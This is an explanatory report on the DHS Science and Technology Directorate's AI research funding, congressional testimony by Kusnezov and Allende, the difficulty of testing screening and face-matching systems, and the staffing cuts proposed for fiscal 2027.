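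In testimony to the House appropriations subcommittee on April 10, 2024, Mayorkas complained that the fiscal 2024 budget had taken away essential research money and that the "compounding effects" would last for years. He did not name the Directorate or give a figure. His point about compounding is plausible, since a project that loses its money halfway through may also lose its team, and restarting it costs more than continuing would have. But David Joyce, the Ohio Republican who chaired the hearing, spent most of his opening remarks on the border and began his questions with the removal of migrants.

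It is hard to say how much of the Directorate's money went to AI, partly because a luggage-scanning project may count as aviation security in a research budget even if most of the work is on a neural network. The President's *Budget of the U. S. Government for Fiscal Year 2025* included $5 million to open an office at DHS to coordinate work on AI, but that was a request for the department, not the Directorate.

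### The October 2023 briefing

Kusnezov did have a chance to talk on Capitol Hill about research cuts on October 26, 2023, when the Security Industry Association, a trade group for companies that sell security products, held a lunchtime event in a House office building. According to the association's announcement, *SIA Congressional Briefing* (2023), he was to lead a discussion of AI and other new technologies and report on the AI Task Force. The other listed speakers were Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the House Science Committee, and employees of the technology companies SAIC and NEC.

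Most of the announced topics were uses of AI, such as finding fentanyl and weapons in scans or spotting patterns that might point to a criminal organization. The discussion would also cover how cuts to the Directorate's research funding would "significantly impact" its ability to meet the department's near-term needs. Congress had not yet settled the fiscal 2024 budget, so there was still time to argue against a cut.

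No committee called the briefing, so it was not a hearing. The announcement shows only what the organizers planned, not what Kusnezov said about the cuts. The hosts also had an interest in the subject, because their members sell the kind of equipment the Directorate studies and tests. The warning about research money may well have been right, but at a hearing a committee could have asked Kusnezov which projects he would have to stop.

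### What it takes to test an AI system

Part of this money pays for testing. Hysen had promised Congress that DHS would test its AI for effectiveness and bias, and for most systems that takes more than running the software once and reporting its accuracy.

Testers of the luggage software first have to assemble bags that the developer did not use in training. They report missed guns and false alarms separately, because a change that reduces one usually increases the other. For example, if the software is set to alert an officer on weaker evidence, it will catch more guns but also flag more harmless items, such as hair dryers.

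Both error rates have to be very low. The TSA screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to McNeill (2026) in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*. If software wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, officers would have about 57,000 extra bags to check every day. Missed guns are harder to measure, because real ones are rare and testers have to pack their own. If testers pack 300 guns and the software finds them all, they can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, but only for guns and bags like those in the test. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 guns without a miss.

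The Directorate ran such a test with people at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, two years before Kusnezov arrived. Cameras photographed 582 volunteers from 60 countries, with and without masks, at a Maryland test facility in a setup that imitated an airport or border crossing. The Directorate tried 60 combinations of cameras and face-matching software. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93 percent of the volunteers, and the best identified nearly all. With masks, the median fell to about 77 percent and the best to about 96 percent.

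Those results would help an agency choose what to buy. The average system did nearly as well as the best one on bare faces but much worse on masked ones, so a test without masks would have hidden much of the reason to prefer one product over another. The test also covered the whole process, including the camera's failures to take a good photograph and the software's failures to match one. But an identification rate only shows how often a system recognizes people it should recognize. Finding out whether an impostor could pass as someone else requires a separate test.

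A test like this needs a building that can be laid out like a checkpoint, along with volunteers and staff to recruit them and protect their data. It also needs engineers to connect the vendors' equipment and statisticians to work out how many trials are enough. Luggage tests need real weapons or explosives and somewhere safe to keep them. After the purchase, a vendor's update can change how the software behaves, and testers then have to repeat at least part of the test. An agency can hire contractors for much of this, but it still needs its own staff who can judge the quality of a test.

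### Senators question Kusnezov's successor

AI testing came up when the Senate homeland security committee questioned Pedro Allende, President Trump's nominee for Under Secretary, on July 24, 2025. Allende was then secretary of Florida's Department of Management Services, which handles technology and other state government services. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, reminded him of a task in the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 AI roadmap, from Kusnezov's time in office. The Directorate was to build what it needed to evaluate whether terrorists and criminals could misuse powerful AI models.

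Unlike the test in Maryland, this kind measures whether a model would help someone do harm, and a model can work exactly as intended and still be dangerous. Testers might give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then ask biologists to judge which group came closer to a workable plan for a dangerous pathogen. That requires specialists who understand both the weapon and the software, and a secure place to keep the answers.

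Hassan said the danger was immediate. The week before, OpenAI had released the first model it classified as having a high capability for biological harm. She asked Allende how he would decide which AI risks to prioritize. He replied that he was an attorney and a manager, "not a scientist or an engineer", and would consult the Directorate's experts. He added that the type of model mattered, including its size and whether it was open or closed. People can download and run an open model themselves, which makes it much harder to withdraw or monitor.

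Hassan tried again, asking Allende whether he felt any urgency and what his plan was. According to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations of Pedro Allende, Sean Plankey, Christopher Fox, and Edward O'Connell* (2026), Allende said he "absolutely" felt urgency and mentioned a policy on AI use that his department in Florida had written. He said he couldn't relate that work to the Directorate's because their scopes were so different. When Hassan asked, "How are you qualified for the job?", Allende cited his legal work on cybersecurity, a master's degree in decision and information science, and long experience working with scientists and engineers.

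It was a weak answer to a fair question, because the staff can't decide for the head of the office which risks deserve money first. An Under Secretary doesn't have to be a scientist and can sensibly rely on the staff, but Allende could have said, for example, that he would begin with biological weapons because one successful attack could kill so many people. Hassan promised to follow up, and Allende's answers to post-hearing questions fill ten pages of the printed volume.

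Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked Allende about hidden communication devices in Chinese power equipment. Allende described Florida's work with Idaho National Laboratory on batteries and said the state had sent banned Chinese drones to the University of South Florida for testing, though he did not know the results. When Senator Gary Peters asked about technology to counter drones, Allende said he would ask law enforcement agencies what they needed, then look for products that were already on the market or needed only small changes. If those were not enough, he would turn to specialized research.

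This approach could save time and money, but it makes testing more important. The Directorate learns a good deal about a system's faults by developing it, so when it buys a finished product instead, it has to find the faults through tests or rely on the vendor's account of them.

No senator asked Allende about the Directorate's budget or staff, but Peters pressed Sean Plankey, the nominee to lead CISA, on how he would cope with large cuts at that agency.

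### The House hearing of January 2026

Six months later, on January 21, 2026, Allende testified as Under Secretary before the House Committee on Homeland Security, together with the acting heads of CISA and the TSA. Kusnezov is not known to have testified to Congress while he held that post. Members asked the CISA witness about his agency's workforce, according to the committee's *Homeland Republicans Examine Responsibilities of CISA, TSA, & S&T* (2026).

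In his prepared statement, which the committee published with McNeill's, Allende wrote about drones, security for the 2026 World Cup and his wish to adopt private technology "whenever possible". He did not mention AI. He also gave no figures for the Directorate's budget or staff, although Congress had still not passed the department's regular funding almost four months into the fiscal year.

He did ask Congress to restore other transaction authority, which lets the Directorate make agreements with companies outside the usual contracting rules. Those rules can deter small firms that have never worked for the government. The authority expired on September 30, 2024, while Kusnezov was still in office, and Allende wrote that this had halted several development efforts. So for more than a year, part of the Directorate's difficulty was a legal problem that a larger budget would not have solved.

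### Fewer positions and a slightly larger budget

On April 3, 2026, the administration asked Congress for $754 million for the Directorate for fiscal 2027, $12 million more than in fiscal 2025 but $5 million less than it had requested for 2026. The reposted budget document lists $741.6 million for 2025 and $753.7 million for 2027, which agree with the Congressional Research Service's rounded figures.

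The same copy shows funded positions falling from 573 to 408, a cut of 29 percent. These figures are less certain than the totals because they come only from the repost. Funded positions can be vacant, so the cut would not necessarily mean 165 people losing their jobs. If the figures are right, the Directorate would have about $1.8 million per position, up from $1.3 million. It could still pay for plenty of research, but it would have fewer employees to choose the projects, supervise the contractors and check their results.

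Funding for research and development would rise by $15 million, or 4.7 percent, from the 2026 request, which implies a total of around $330 million. That is far below the $402 million requested under Kusnezov for 2025. Part of the overall budget is also unrelated to research capacity. For instance, the request for construction and equipment was $25 million lower than the year before, mainly because the Directorate needed less money to close its animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York.

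On April 30, less than four weeks after the 2027 request, Congress enacted the fiscal 2026 budget and broke up the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The Directorate received some of that office's research, with $50 million to carry it out and $4 million for support. The 2027 request would put that work in CISA instead. If Congress keeps it in the Directorate and accepts the lower staffing figure, a smaller staff will have more research to manage.

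AI has a clearer place in the FY 2027 request than in the earlier ones. The Directorate asked for $73.9 million for research on cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience, and GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights* lists AI security and assurance technologies as part of that amount. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system will work safely and as intended, so testing is a large part of it. New and expanded projects in this area account for much of the proposed increase in research. But the $73.9 million covers far more than AI, and AI's share could be small.

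The emphasis fits the department's own priorities. DHS had published its first department-wide research plan, with eight priority areas through 2030 but no investment plan. Defense Daily's *First Ever DHS Innovation Plan Lays Out Long-Term Research Priorities* reported that the Directorate would prepare a roadmap for each area to guide budgets from fiscal 2027. Five months after the plan came out, department leaders ranked cybersecurity and AI as the top two areas, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Tabs Cyber and AI as Innovation R&D Priorities*. Jonathan McEntee, a Directorate official, said the AI working group had looked at computing infrastructure, data, risk and oversight, and the workforce.

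The proposed staffing cuts are the hardest part of the request to reconcile with that ranking. In addition to fewer positions at the Directorate, the administration proposed cutting $33 million from AI Corps staff and related software development. The AI Corps is in the department's separate Management Directorate, so this cut would not directly reduce testing at the Science and Technology Directorate. It would leave DHS with fewer AI specialists elsewhere to help agencies understand the results.
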